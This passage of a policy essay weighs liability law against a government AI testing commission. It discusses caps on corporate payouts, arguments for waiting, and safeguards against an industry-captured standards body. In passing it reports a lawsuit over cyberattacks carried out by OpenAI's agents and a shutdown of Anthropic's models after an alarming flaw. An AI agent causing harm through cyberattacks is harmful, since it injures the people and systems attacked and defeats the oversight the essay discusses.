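Liability law could prevent some harm without any thresholds. If companies had to pay for the harm they caused, they would have a reason to use everything they knew about their models to prevent it, including things no inspector would think to ask about. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, so courts may soon begin to decide what counts as reasonable care.

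The threat of liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If a company worth $50 billion has a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $50 million. It therefore has little reason to spend more than that on prevention. A small developer of open-weight models has even less to lose. It may also be impossible to prove which model an attacker used.

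Amodei wants both regulation and liability, with no immunity for companies just because they comply with the rules. A commission would help the courts, because a judge deciding whether a developer was careless could start from the commission's published thresholds.

Some people would rather wait until scientists agree more. Hassabis said in October that even researchers have "no complete consensus" on what the risks are or how big they are, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). There is also a practical case for a short delay, because a government that designed its commission in the spring could learn from three developments. By the end of January, the first deadlines under the White House accord will have passed, California's legislators will have seen the first bills, and the Standards Authority may have started work.

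Waiting a few months for that purpose would do little harm. Waiting for consensus is harder to justify, because a commission with the right to test unreleased models would produce much of the evidence that might lead people to agree.

The June shutdown of Anthropic's models is the best argument for creating a commission now. As TechCentral notes, Hassabis's system would have tested Fable 5 against a published protocol before its release, and the company and the testers would have had an agreed way to handle a flaw found later. Without such a process, a minister had to improvise. The same could happen after the next alarming discovery, and a frightened government without thresholds may do too much or too little.

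A weak commission could nevertheless be worse than none. Tom Wheeler, the former telecommunications regulator, warns that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems" and lets governments appear to be acting. Customers and judges might conclude from such a body's certificate that a model was safe, when the testers had only failed to find a problem in 30 days. The danger is greatest when companies fund and staff the body and can leave it, as is planned for the Standards Authority.

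Three changes would make a commission much harder to misuse. First, a compulsory levy would pay for it, so that no company could withdraw funding over a bad result. Second, it would have a legal right to test models before release. Third, it would publish its findings even when ministers overruled them, along with the dangers it had not been able to rule out. The American government seems unlikely to agree to all of this soon, but California could adopt most of it for companies that operate in the state, and the EU already has many of the powers it would need.
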